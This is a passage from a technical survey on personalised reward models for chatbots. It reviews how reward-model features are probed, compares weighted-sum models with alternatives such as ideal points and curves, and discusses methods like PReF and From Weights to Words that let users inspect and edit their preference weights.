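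In the easier version of the test, with two labels per quality, the best reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for the baseline built on the chat version of the same model. Most of the information is therefore available without the reward model's large-scale preference training. The difference was largest for harmlessness, where the reward model scored 90.9% and the baseline 80.4%. For verbosity, they scored 82.2% and 79.1% respectively.

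Some of the high accuracies may also mean little. Five different reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity in a test with 1,038 examples. That would be a strange coincidence unless the classifiers were giving nearly every response the most common label, in which case they could score 90.9% without learning anything about complexity. To rule this out, the study would need to report the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

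Even a perfect probe can't show that a reward model uses a concept the probe finds. Suppose the model computes two internal numbers, accuracy and warmth, and its final layer weights them 1 and 0. A probe would recover warmth perfectly, although warmth has no effect on the score.

Huo and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence about whether reward models use the qualities they encode. First, they trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a chatbot. When probes detected a quality more accurately in a reward model, the resulting chatbot tended to do better on that quality. The correlation was above 0.8 for all six qualities. But more training data could improve both probe accuracy and the chatbots, so the correlation doesn't prove that the encoded quality caused the improvement.

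Second, they measured how close each response's internal numbers are to the average for responses with each label. They take a short distance as a sign that the model relies on that quality. For example, a request for instructions to make a pipe bomb is close to the averages for harmlessness, but this may only show that it resembles other responses on dangerous subjects. A more informative finding is that some responses are far from the averages for all six qualities. The researchers concede that they don't know what determines the rewards there, so the six qualities don't seem to cover everything a reward model responds to.

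### Checking features against annotators' explanations

People's own explanations bear more directly on what they judge by. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote why they preferred a response, and WIMHF doesn't use these explanations to find its features. For 5,000 random response pairs, Movva and colleagues had a language model check whether the annotator's explanation matched any of the roughly four features active in that pair. It matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when the model checked four random inactive features instead.

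The gap is too large to be luck, but irrelevant features still matched one time in three, which suggests that many explanations or descriptions are vague, or that the language model accepted loose matches. If a third of explanations would match anything, about 41% match for a better reason. This correction is rough because it assumes that accidental matches are equally common in both cases.

The comparison is also an easier test than it looks. Only active features describe something that differs between the two responses. Anyone explaining a choice will mention a difference, so active features would match the explanations more often even if they had nothing to do with the choice. A harder test would compare the active feature that best predicts the vote with the other active features in the same pair. If the explanations matched the most predictive feature more often, that would be better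 evidence that people judge by it.

Movva and colleagues also asked three machine learning researchers from outside the project to rate 47 features that predicted votes in five datasets. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable, meaning that the description was clear and a rater could easily decide whether a response fitted it. Forty-one were helpful, meaning that the rater would want to explore them further. These ratings concern the wording of the descriptions more than the features themselves, and a clear description can still describe its feature badly. Movva and colleagues call the exercise a basic "sniff test".

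The descriptions that sound most like human criteria aren't necessarily the most predictive. Inverse Constitutional AI often finds general principles, such as answering a question directly with specifics. WIMHF's narrower features, such as an emphasis on luxury or sustainability, are more predictive, but people are less likely to give them as reasons. Movva and colleagues took each method's top ten descriptions on each of five datasets and tested how many significantly predicted votes after accounting for length and the other descriptions. For WIMHF, 43 of 50 did, compared with 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI.

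### Are people's explanations a sound standard?

When an annotator's explanation doesn't match any feature, a feature may be bad, or the annotator may be wrong about their own reasons. Movva and colleagues raise the second possibility and cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often base explanations of their choices on general beliefs about what makes a good reason, not on direct observation of their own thinking.

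Critics argued that this conclusion was too broad. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, pointed out that in many of the experiments each participant saw only one treatment, so none could have noticed the difference between treatments that they were supposed to report. They proposed asking when people can explain their choices accurately, instead of whether they can.

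*Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) reinterprets the stockings study. Shoppers who look from left to right, and switch to the next pair whenever it is at least as good, will end up with the pair on the right. They would then be correct to say that they judged by quality, because position would have affected their choice only through the order in which they looked.

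A learned feature can also predict choices without being the criterion behind them. A position feature would predict the shoppers' choices very well and have a perfect description, but quality would still be the criterion. When a feature conflicts with an explanation, better prediction doesn't by itself make the feature right.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people report most accurately on what they are paying attention to at the time, and less accurately when researchers later ask for general reasons. An annotator's explanation of a choice between visible responses should therefore be fairly reliable, and more so than a statement made in advance about how much they value factuality. This may be part of why such advance statements corresponded so weakly to participants' later explanations in PRISM. The same caution applies when users endorse a profile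 that a system has inferred about them.

Explanations can therefore suggest criteria but can't establish which one a person used. To test the sustainability feature, researchers could remove the environmental advice from responses that annotators rejected and leave everything else the same. If annotators still reject the edited responses, the advice wasn't the reason. If the edited responses do better, researchers could repeat the test on prompts where the environment is relevant to find out whether annotators dislike the subject or its irrelevance.

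## Is a weighted sum the right model of human judgement?

Even a feature that exactly matches a person's criterion can mislead if the person doesn't combine criteria by adding them up. A weighted sum rests on three assumptions about how people judge, and exceptions to each are easy to think of.

### What adding up assumes

Monotonicity means that, for a given person, more of a feature is always better or always worse. Suppose someone prefers answers of about 300 words to answers of 100 or 600. Preferring 300 words to 100 implies a positive weight on length, but preferring 300 to 600 implies a negative one, so no weight fits both choices.

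Additivity means features trade off at a constant rate. The table shows a person who rejects any answer with a dangerous error but cares more about warmth once an answer is safe.

| Situation | Warmer answer (accuracy, warmth) | More accurate answer (accuracy, warmth) | The person prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warmer answer has a dangerous error | (3, 9) | (5, 3) | The more accurate one |
| Both answers are safe | (8, 9) | (10, 3) | The warmer one |

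In both rows, one answer is 2 points more accurate and 6 points less warm. A weighted sum depends only on these differences, so any given set of weights predicts the same choice in both rows. If accuracy has enough weight to rule out the dangerous answer, the model also picks the colder answer when both are safe.

Constancy means that the weights stay the same across prompts. Suppose a person gives humour a weight of 2 in a birthday speech and −2 in a letter of condolence. If one response is 1 point funnier, the person picks it 88% of the time for the speech and 12% of the time for the letter. With equally many prompts of each kind, the best single weight is 0. The model then predicts 50% every time, which wrongly implies that a person with strong opinions about humour is indifferent to it.

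### What a mistaken linear model gets wrong

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, keep monotonicity but drop additivity. They study reviewers who score an item on several named criteria and then give it an overall score. Their only assumption about the function f linking the two is that the overall score never falls when one criterion's score rises and the others stay the same. This allows thresholds, diminishing returns and criteria that reinforce each other.

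They prove that for some functions of this kind, even the best linear model has an error comparable to that of random guessing, up to a constant factor. More data doesn't help, and neither does adding a curve for each criterion and products of criteria. For example, if a person prefers scores of (1, 2) to (2, 1), a linear model must give the second criterion more weight, so it also predicts that they prefer (2, 3) to (3, 2). That prediction will be wrong for someone whose priorities change once both scores are acceptable. These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how common they are.

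Another of their results matters more for interpreting the weights. Even with noiseless data, a linear model can make one criterion look more important than another that counts just as much. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if it is both accurate and relevant, and 0 otherwise. A dataset contains 10 answers with both qualities, 30 that are accurate but irrelevant, and 10 that are relevant but inaccurate. Fitting a₁ × accuracy + a₂ × relevance by least squares gives a₁ = 0.14 and a₂ = 0.43. Relevance looks three times as important only because the dataset has three times as many accurate but irrelevant answers as relevant but inaccurate ones.

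### Hotels, papers and unexplained variation

Kitch and Shah learn f from data by fitting a flexible non-decreasing function with a penalty for departing from a straight line. They use held-out data to choose the penalty's strength. They tested the method on 332,349 Tripadvisor reviews from 2019. Each traveller rated a hotel from 1 to 5 overall and on value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality.

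| Squared error on test reviews | Linear model | Flexible function |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.245 | 0.217 |
| Part that a better function could remove | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Part that no non-decreasing function could remove | 0.204 | 0.204 |

About 83% of the linear model's error would remain with even the best non-decreasing function of the six ratings. The flexible function removed about two-thirds of the other 17%. The true floor is probably higher than 83%, because Kitch and Shah estimated it by fitting a function to the test reviews themselves. Some of the remaining variation may come from differences between travellers, which personal weights could capture. The rest may come from inconsistency or from aspects of a stay that the six ratings leave out.

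The trade-offs were not constant either. With the other ratings fixed at 3 stars, increasing the service rating from 1 to 2 stars raised the overall rating considerably, but increasing it from 4 to 5 had almost no effect. Kitch and Shah found a different pattern in 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. An extra point on one criterion raised a paper's overall rating by about 0.4 points when its scores on the other criteria were low, and by about 1.2 points when they were high. Of the versions they tried, the purely linear model did worst on held-out reviews.

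A more flexible formula can't make up for missing criteria. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, used several automatic methods to find criteria behind public judgements such as upvotes, prizes and paper acceptances. They trained one language model on the criterion scores alone and another on both the scores and the full text, so neither was limited to a weighted sum. The criteria accounted for at least 85% of the shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The researchers claim only that their criteria miss the rest, not that people can't put it into words.

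### Ideal points

Several models relax the assumptions of the weighted sum. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the ideal-point model, in which a person has a preferred level u of each feature and likes a response less the further it is from those levels:

r(A) = −[(φ₁(A) − u₁)² + (φ₂(A) − u₂)² + …]

An ideal-point model scores an answer by its negative squared distance from what a person wants. For someone who wants 300 words, with length measured in hundreds of words, answers of 100, 300 and 600 words score −4, 0 and −9. *As you like it* (2018) cites evidence that ideal points describe behaviour better than models based on a few hidden factors, which ordinarily can't represent a quality that people like only up to a point. *PAL* (2024) applies ideal points to reward models for language models.

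This formula treats all features as equally important and independent of each other. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, replace it with

r(A) = −(φ(A) − u)ᵀM(φ(A) − u)

where the matrix M sets how much each feature matters and how features interact. In their example, a shopper who likes one material in a $50 shoe might want a different one at $200. Xu and Davenport estimate u and M together from comparisons, assuming that the features are already known.

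A target such as 300 words is probably easier to understand than a weight. But if a person doesn't care about some feature, a system can't infer a preferred level from their comparisons, so any target it displays for that feature would be arbitrary.

### Curves and interacting criteria

Multi-criteria decision analysis, a field that helps people to compare options by several standards, offers another solution. Liu, Kadziński and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria*, start from a sum of curves:

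U(A) = u₁(φ₁(A)) + u₂(φ₂(A)) + …

Each curve consists of straight segments with different slopes, which is enough to handle the dangerous error. Suppose each point of accuracy is worth 4 up to a score of 5 and 1 after that, and each point of warmth is worth 1. When the warmer answer is dangerous, the other answer's advantage in accuracy is worth 8 and the warmer one's advantage in warmth is worth 6, so the more accurate answer leads by 2. When both are safe, the accuracy advantage is worth only 2, so the warmer answer leads by 4.

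A separate curve for each criterion can't represent someone who values warmth only in an accurate answer, because the value of warmth depends on accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore add a positive or negative term for each pair of criteria that interact. In their example of buying a computer, high speed and a low price are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, but high speed and many processor cores are worth less than that sum because they usually occur together.

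The Choquet integral, an older method, gives every combination of criteria its own importance. With two criteria, it can take the form

r(A) = 0.4 × accuracy + 0.6 × min(accuracy, warmth)

If a model uses the smaller of the accuracy and warmth scores, raising warmth from 3 to 9 adds 3.6 points when accuracy is 9 but nothing when accuracy is 3. Taking the smaller score makes sense only if a 3 for accuracy means the same as a 3 for warmth. Liu and colleagues call this need for a common scale "a serious burden", and their own pair terms avoid it.

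### Weights that depend on the prompt

To relax constancy, a model can compute the weights from the prompt x:

r(x, A) = w(x)·φ(A)

ArmoRM and the mixtures of experts do this with weights that all users share. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing tasks for online shops, provides some evidence that varying the weights by task helps. On 68 tasks, separate weights for each task matched people's preferences 3.81 percentage points more often than a single set of weights.

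The cost rises quickly when the weights also have to be personal. The table assumes 32 features.

| Model | Numbers to fit per person | What the person would have to read |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32 | One weight per feature |
| Ideal point, all features equally important | 32 | One target per feature |
| Curves with four segments | 128 | One curve per feature |
| Separate weights for ten kinds of prompt | 320 | Ten lists of weights |
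| Weighted sum with a term for every pair | 528 | 32 weights and 496 interactions |
| Ideal point with a personal matrix M | 560 | 32 targets and a matrix |

The median Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, about two per weight even for a plain weighted sum. Kitch and Shah's flexible function needs even more data. Their bound on the function's error shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d) for N ratings and d criteria, so halving it takes about 64 times as much data with six criteria and about 4 billion times as much with 32. For a linear model, halving it takes only about twice as much, if the model's assumptions are right.

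Sharing the complicated part of the model across users saves data, as in the reward-feature model. For example, all users could share the matrix M and differ only in their targets. This works only if people with different targets still trade off the criteria in similar ways.

### What a person notices

All of these models treat a choice as evidence of what the person values, but it also depends on what they noticed. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula with

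η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the person would see after careful thought, and β is how much attention they pay to it. η covers habits unrelated to this difference, such as picking the answer shown first.

Suppose η is 0. A person picks response A 55% of the time if it is better by 4 points and attention is 0.05, and also if it is better by 0.2 points and attention is 1. In the first case, response B might contain a serious mistake that few readers catch, while in the second the two responses are almost equally good. An ordinary reward model gives both pairs the same small gap.

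Xing proves that choices alone can't separate value, attention and habit. Whatever values an analyst assigns to the responses, some combination of attention and habit reproduces the observed choices exactly. A larger model or more votes can't resolve this without further assumptions or other kinds of measurement.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but C's flaw is easiest to see next to B. A then wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, while B beats C 88% of the time. The majority picks the better item in every pair, but if each pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ranks B above A because B wins 64% of its comparisons overall and A wins only 60%.

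A person's weight on accuracy depends partly on how often they catch mistakes. Someone who cares a lot about accuracy but rarely checks facts will get a low weight, and would have good reason to raise it.

The evidence from real votes is weaker than the theory. Xing analysed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models and found that no single score per model fits them exactly. About 4.2% of the variation was cyclic (A tends to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A), compared with 2.5% expected by chance. But Xing points out that pooling different voters and prompts could also cause the excess, which weakens when ties count as half a win.

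Response times might help measure the size of a difference. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This may not carry over to reading chatbot answers, where someone who misses a mistake may decide quickly.

### Indifference hidden by forced choices

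Many comparison forms make people pick one response even if they have no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how much this hides. If half of the annotators pick response A and half pick B, any of these could be true:

- Half of them consistently prefer A and the other half consistently prefer B.
- Each of them has a preference at the time, but it changes at random from one occasion to the next.
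- None of them has a preference, and they pick one only because the form requires it.

Personal weights can help only with stable disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices reveal the average preference between two responses. But unless everyone picks the same response, these choices can't show how much of the disagreement is stable or how many people are indifferent.

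Asking the same annotators to repeat their comparisons would show how much of their disagreement is stable. For example, if two annotators disagree 50% of the time, but an annotator who answers twice gives different answers only 10% of the time, the 40-point gap comes from stable differences between people. Letting annotators choose neither response would show when they are indifferent. Both changes are needed to distinguish stable differences, inconsistent answers and indifference. The researchers tested their method only on simulated data.

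The proof treats each question separately and doesn't use rater identifiers. A reward-feature model uses each person's choices across many prompts, so it can detect a stable taste without repeating a question, if its features capture that taste. But it still gives weights near zero to both indifferent and inconsistent people.

### Why a weighted sum may still be good enough

A weighted sum can represent non-linear preferences, because its features can be non-linear. If x is length in hundreds of words, the ideal-point reward for the person who wants 300 words is −(x − 3)² = 6x − x² − 9, and the 9 cancels out in any comparison. A model with length and squared length as two features can therefore represent this person's preferences exactly, with weights of 6 and −1.

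The reward-feature model takes the prompt as input along with the answer, so a feature could in principle measure whether an answer is free of dangerous errors, or whether its humour suits the occasion. With enough such features, the model can represent each person's judgement however complicated it is, and only the differences between people have to be linear in the features. Compositional preference models are less flexible because they add up fixed scores on named criteria. WIMHF's features can't depend on the prompt.

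This flexibility makes the weights harder to edit. A person who wanted 400 words instead of 300 would have to raise the weight on length from 6 to 8 and leave the weight on squared length unchanged.

Weighted sums can also predict well when people don't think in weighted sums. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict professors' ratings of 111 psychology graduate students from an exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college. The admissions committee's ratings correlated only 0.19 with the professors' later ratings, although this figure covers just 23 students. A regression with fitted weights reached 0.38 in cross-validation, and equal weights reached 0.48.

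Dawes argues that people are good at knowing which variables matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. A weighted sum combines them well when higher values of each variable predict a better outcome, whatever the values of the others. It can also imitate an individual expert's judgements. In several studies, linear models built this way predicted outcomes better than the experts did, probably because the models left out the experts' inconsistency. Dawes notes that the models' success doesn't mean the experts were computing a weighted sum.

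The argument applies only partly to personal taste. Dawes's experts were predicting facts such as grades, so researchers could check who was right when the model and an expert disagreed. Researchers have no such check on whether someone prefers a warm answer. When a weighted sum disagrees with a person's choice, it may have removed noise or misrepresented the person.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) also supports using linear models for prediction. It reports that no predictor based on a language model was more accurate than a weighted sum, even with access to participants' written explanations. Kitch and Shah cite a study of kidney allocation in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. The two findings are compatible because a weighted sum can approximate a threshold well enough to predict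 most choices.

When there are few ratings, assuming the wrong formula may add little error. Kitch and Shah simulated people who judge by the lowest of their weighted criterion scores, which is far from a weighted sum. The linear model's average error was about 1.2 times the flexible function's with 50 ratings, but more than 13 times with 1,000. Kitch and Shah suspect that linear regression may be enough for predicting scores from noisy data, and that their method is more useful for learning what people care about.

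Dawes also gives a reason to be cautious about interpreting individual weights. He estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per variable before they do better than equal weights, which would mean 480 to 640 observations for 32 features.

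## How can users inspect and change their weights?

Users can set their weights by answering more comparisons and letting the system refit the weights, by saying which features mattered in each choice, or by directly editing the weights or a description of them.

| Way to set weights | What the user must be able to do | What the features must be | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More comparisons | Choose between responses | Good predictors of choices | It takes many answers, and the fit can't separate wishes from habits |
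| Saying which features mattered | Report their own reasons | Named and measured separately | The system treats a reason the user left out as irrelevant |
| Editing weights or descriptions | Know what they want in general | Accurately named and separate | The edit changes other qualities too |

A single comparison conveys at most one bit of information, while an edit can convey far more.

### Choosing the next comparison

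*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* introduced PReF, a method designed to learn as much as possible from each comparison. PReF arranges the training votes in a table with one row per user and one column per pair of responses. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a table with a few factors, gives rough starting values for the users' weights and the pairs' features. Training then adjusts both by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large weights. Results varied much more from run to run when the starting values were random.

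For a new user, PReF freezes the features and refits the weights by logistic regression after each answer. To pick the next question, it estimates how uncertain its prediction would be for a pair with feature difference φ:

uncertainty ∝ √(φᵀH⁻¹φ), where H = Σ p(1 − p)φₛφₛᵀ + βI

The sum runs over the comparisons the user has already answered. φₛ is the feature difference in each one, p is the probability the current weights assign to one of the responses, and β is the strength of the penalty. H grows in the directions that past questions have covered, so the uncertainty shrinks there.

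Suppose a user has compared ten pairs of responses that differed by 1 point in accuracy and not at all in warmth, and picked the more accurate response five times. With β = 0.1, the square root is 0.62 for another such pair and 3.16 for a pair that differs by 1 point in warmth alone. PReF would therefore ask about warmth next. To create the question, it steers a language model towards two responses that lie on opposite sides of the most uncertain direction. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

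The developers also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared two answers to 30 prompts. PReF learned a volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a version personalised with those weights. Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). That interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 test choices were independent, so the benefit probably varied a lot between volunteers.

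PReF learned its features from 84 simulated users with traits such as a preference for concise answers, so it is encouraging that the features also helped real people. But the volunteers never compared answers personalised for them with answers personalised for someone else. One set of weights averaged over all 28 volunteers might have worked just as well, as shared weights did on Community Alignment.

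PReF also did better than participants' own written instructions in a test on PRISM. Responses that followed the instructions beat the default responses 61.9% of the time, while PReF's responses beat them 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. However, a language model picked the winners, and PReF's training data included many synthetic judgements.

### Saying which features mattered

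A choice between two mushrooms shows which one a forager prefers, but not whether color, smell or weight decided it. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the user therefore picks an example, says which example is better on each feature, and describes the features that mattered for the choice. Training gives equal importance to choices between whole examples and choices between single features.

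The description also lets the system create extra comparisons. If the user doesn't mention a feature, the system assumes it was irrelevant, swaps its values between the two examples, and keeps the same winner. Suppose a user prefers response A, which is 2 points more accurate than B but 1 point less warm, and mentions only accuracy. Swapping the warmth scores creates a second pair in which A still wins but is now 1 point warmer than B. Both pairs raise the weight on accuracy. If the warmth weight is zero, their effects on it cancel out. With five unmentioned features that all differ, one answer yields 32 comparisons.

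In simulations with six mushroom features, this method learned more accurate rewards from fewer examples than ordinary comparisons did. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, because the system could then rule out the other five. The method also beat ordinary comparisons in a flight-booking task for which real people wrote the descriptions, such as "the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 identified which of eight flight features each description referred to.

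Thirty-six people then answered 30 questions each about the mushrooms, with 12 people for each type of question. The full method again produced the most accurate rewards. People who used it didn't report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than people who only picked mushrooms. A third group, who rated single features without describing what mattered, did take longer, which is odd because they had less to do than the full-method group. With 12 people per group, such differences may be due to chance, and the study can't show that descriptions take no extra effort.

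Peng and colleagues also gave participants the reward functions, taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, and asked them to answer accordingly, so the participants weren't expressing their own tastes. The study shows that people can communicate weights they already know. A chatbot user may not know theirs, and the shoppers in the stockings study never mentioned position as a reason for their choices. If a user's choices depend on length but they never mention it, the swaps push the weight on length towards zero, and the explanation makes the model worse than the choice alone would have. Peng and colleagues also point out that swapping features may be hard in text. For example, a program can exchange the colors of two mushrooms but not the toxicity of two essays.

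### Which stated preferences match people's ratings?

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests how well people's stated priorities match their ratings, using 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 PRISM participants. Participants had first stated how important seven attributes were to them, and the paper pairs each attribute with a measure computed from the response text, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. Participants who gave an attribute a higher priority put hardly more weight on its text measure when rating responses, with an average increase of 0.09 rating points on a 100-point scale (standard error 0.08).

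Poor measures explain at least part of this. For example, the density of numbers and names was almost unrelated to how factual participants thought a response was. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured each attribute by how strong other participants thought each chatbot was on it. With this measure, the weight rose by 0.93 points. People's priorities do seem meaningful, but a control labelled "factuality" may adjust something other than what they mean by the word.

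Written feedback from participants suggests that people can set a weight on length more reliably than one on a broad virtue. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length a lower weight in other conversations, and those who asked for longer answers gave it a higher weight. The link also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. Oddly, they found no clear link between a request and the ratings in the same conversation. Their rules for detecting requests missed about four out of five.

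Even an accurate statement may not improve predictions much. Personal information improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone's shared taste.

### From Weights to Words: finding dimensions with names

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, combine choices with edits. Their method first finds a short list of named dimensions for a subject such as films, using Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba:

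1. The program samples 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. The language model gives five reasons why someone might choose each option. It must phrase them as general tastes, such as a liking for slow-building tension.
3. It merges the reasons into about 50 themes and condenses these into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends.
4. It compares pairs of options on each dimension, in both orders, and the program discards inconsistent verdicts. A Bradley-Terry model turns the remaining verdicts into a score for every option.
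5. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, finds the direction v in a space of 4,096-number embeddings that best predicts those scores.

For example, the film dimension "emotional depth" has *Meet the Spartans* at its low end and *The Color Purple* at its high end. An option's feature value is v·φ, where φ is its embedding, so the method can score a new film without querying the language model again. As in FaST, a language model first supplies the names of the dimensions, so the list may leave out some motives.

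### Correcting an inference from one choice

After each choice, the system shows the three dimensions on which the two options differ most, relative to each dimension's usual range, and makes a provisional inference about each. If someone picks a comedy with little action over an action film, it might display "You love humor intensity" and "You aren't into action intensity". The wording depends on the size of the difference, which the system sorts into five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love" for films.

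Wojtowicz and colleagues tested two ways of responding. In one, the participant affirms or removes each inference. In the other, they pick any of the five levels. Each level stands for a number, and the system averages the numbers for each dimension over all the trials that displayed that dimension.

Suppose the five levels stand for −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the system draws four inferences about humor: 2, 1, 1 and −1. Their average is 0.75. If the participant removes the last one, it counts as 0 and the average rises to 1. If they change it to "love", the average rises to 1.5. Removing an inference can't express the opposite preference, so a person who chose a serious film despite loving comedies needs the five levels to correct the inference.

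The averages form a profile w̄, which the program rescales to the same overall size as the weights fitted to choices alone. The final weights w minimise

−Σ log σ(w·uₜ) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖²

where uₜ is the difference between the chosen and rejected options on the named dimensions in choice t. The first term favors weights that predict the choices, the second penalises large weights, and the third pulls the weights towards the participant's feedback. With μ = 0, the feedback has no effect.

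For a single dimension, the result is roughly a weighted average of the weight from choices and the weight from feedback. If we ignore λ, the feedback's share is μ/(μ + h), where h is the sum of p(1 − p)u² over the choices. With μ = 2 and 20 choices at p = 0.5 between options that differ by 1, h is 5 and the feedback's share is 29%. If the options differ by only 0.1, h is 0.05 and the share is 98%. Rescaling w̄ doesn't remove this dependence on units, so a developer has to tune μ for each subject. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot study with about 50 people.

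### Two experiments on dilemmas and films

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments and published their hypotheses in advance. In one, 450 people chose the more ethical or understandable action in moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Each participant made 20 choices, and each experiment used ten named dimensions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group only made choices, and for them the researchers compared a model restricted to the ten named dimensions with one restricted to ten random directions. The other two groups also gave feedback, each in one of the two forms. For these groups, both models used the named dimensions, but only one used the feedback.

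The table shows accuracy gains, in percentage points, on choices left out of the fitting. For the tuned figures, the researchers picked λ, μ and the numbers behind the five levels using some participants' data and measured the gain on other participants. The live figures use the settings that ran during the experiment. An asterisk marks gains that aren't statistically significant.

| Comparison | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, tuned | Films, live |
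|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Adding affirm-or-remove feedback | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7* | +0.1* |
| Adding five-level feedback | +2.3 | +1.1* | +2.6 | +0.5* |

The named dimensions produced the largest gains, without any editing. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the named dimensions also predicted better than ten principal components on dilemmas and about equally well on films, so using readable dimensions did not reduce accuracy in these two subjects.

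Feedback helped less. It helped most after only a few choices, and with more choices the models with and without it converged. The participants' corrections may not account for the whole gain. If someone affirms every inference, w̄ is roughly the average difference between the options they chose and those they rejected, which is a sensible estimate of their taste and could stabilize a model fitted to 20 choices. To isolate the effect of the corrections, the researchers would have to compare the participants' feedback with the same inferences uncorrected.

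After the 20 choices, participants in the feedback groups saw two summaries of their preferences, one from each model, and rated which was more accurate. In both experiments they preferred the summary from the model that used their feedback, and the preference was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas. They also rated one prediction from each model, and on average rated that same model's prediction higher.

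These judgements concern the live settings, where neither form of feedback significantly improved accuracy on films, so people preferred profiles that predicted their choices no better. One likely reason is that the preferred profile repeats what they had just told the system. Someone who has removed "You love action intensity" several times will find a profile without it more accurate, whatever films they then choose. They may be right about what they want and choose differently out of habit, but the experiment can't show that.

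### Named dimensions for chatbot answers

The experiments didn't cover chatbot answers, where the same method finds much weaker dimensions. Wojtowicz and colleagues used 50 responses to derive 15 dimensions, including conciseness, structure, clarity, depth and practicality.

| Subject | Dimensions | Share of variance captured | Share of what principal components capture | Average independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
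| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% | 0.88 |
| Films | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% | 0.84 |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% | 0.90 |
| Chatbot responses | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% | 0.54 |

The 15 dimensions capture only about 6% of the variation between responses' embeddings. Much of the total variation comes from the topic, so this doesn't mean the dimensions capture only 6% of what people care about. Still, the figure is low enough that the list could be missing many qualities. Fifty responses are also very few for finding directions in embeddings of 4,096 numbers each.

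The overlap between dimensions is a more direct problem for editing. Independence is 1 if a dimension can't be predicted at all from the others and 0 if it can be predicted perfectly. Practicality scores 0.38, so the other 14 dimensions account for 62% of its variation. Separate controls for practicality, actionability and efficiency may therefore have overlapping effects.

### When does an edit do what the user expects?

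Changing the weight on one feature can change others, even if the feature is correctly named and measured. Suppose a system's probability of writing a response is proportional to its usual probability times e^reward, and that conciseness and depth follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.8. Raising the weight on conciseness by 1 then raises average conciseness by 1 and lowers average depth by 0.8. The user can hold depth steady by also raising its weight by 0.8, but conciseness then rises by only 0.36, because more concise answers with the same depth are rare.

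A mixed feature, such as one labelled "accuracy" that also measures warmth, is worse than two correlated features because the user doesn't know what to compensate for. Better estimates of the user's weights wouldn't solve either problem. Separating correlated features requires responses in which the two qualities vary separately, and fixing a mixed feature requires different features.

Users also need to know that a larger weight means an attribute matters more only if the attributes vary by similar amounts. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns weights on named attributes of decision rules and lets people inspect them. In the paper's example, a lender with a weight of 0.3 on approval rate and 0.8 on fairness is said to care more about fairness. But if approval rates differ by 0.4 between the available rules and fairness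 by 0.1, approval contributes a difference of 0.12 and fairness only 0.08.

An edit also has to last. The formula in *From Weights to Words* treats feedback as evidence about a person's taste, so new choices can outweigh it. In the example where feedback counts for 29% after 20 choices, it counts for only 4% after 200 similar ones. This is sensible for prediction, but if someone turns down emotional language because they want to stop responding to it, the weight would drift back as they kept choosing emotional answers. To give this person control, the system would have to keep the edited weight fixed until they change it again.

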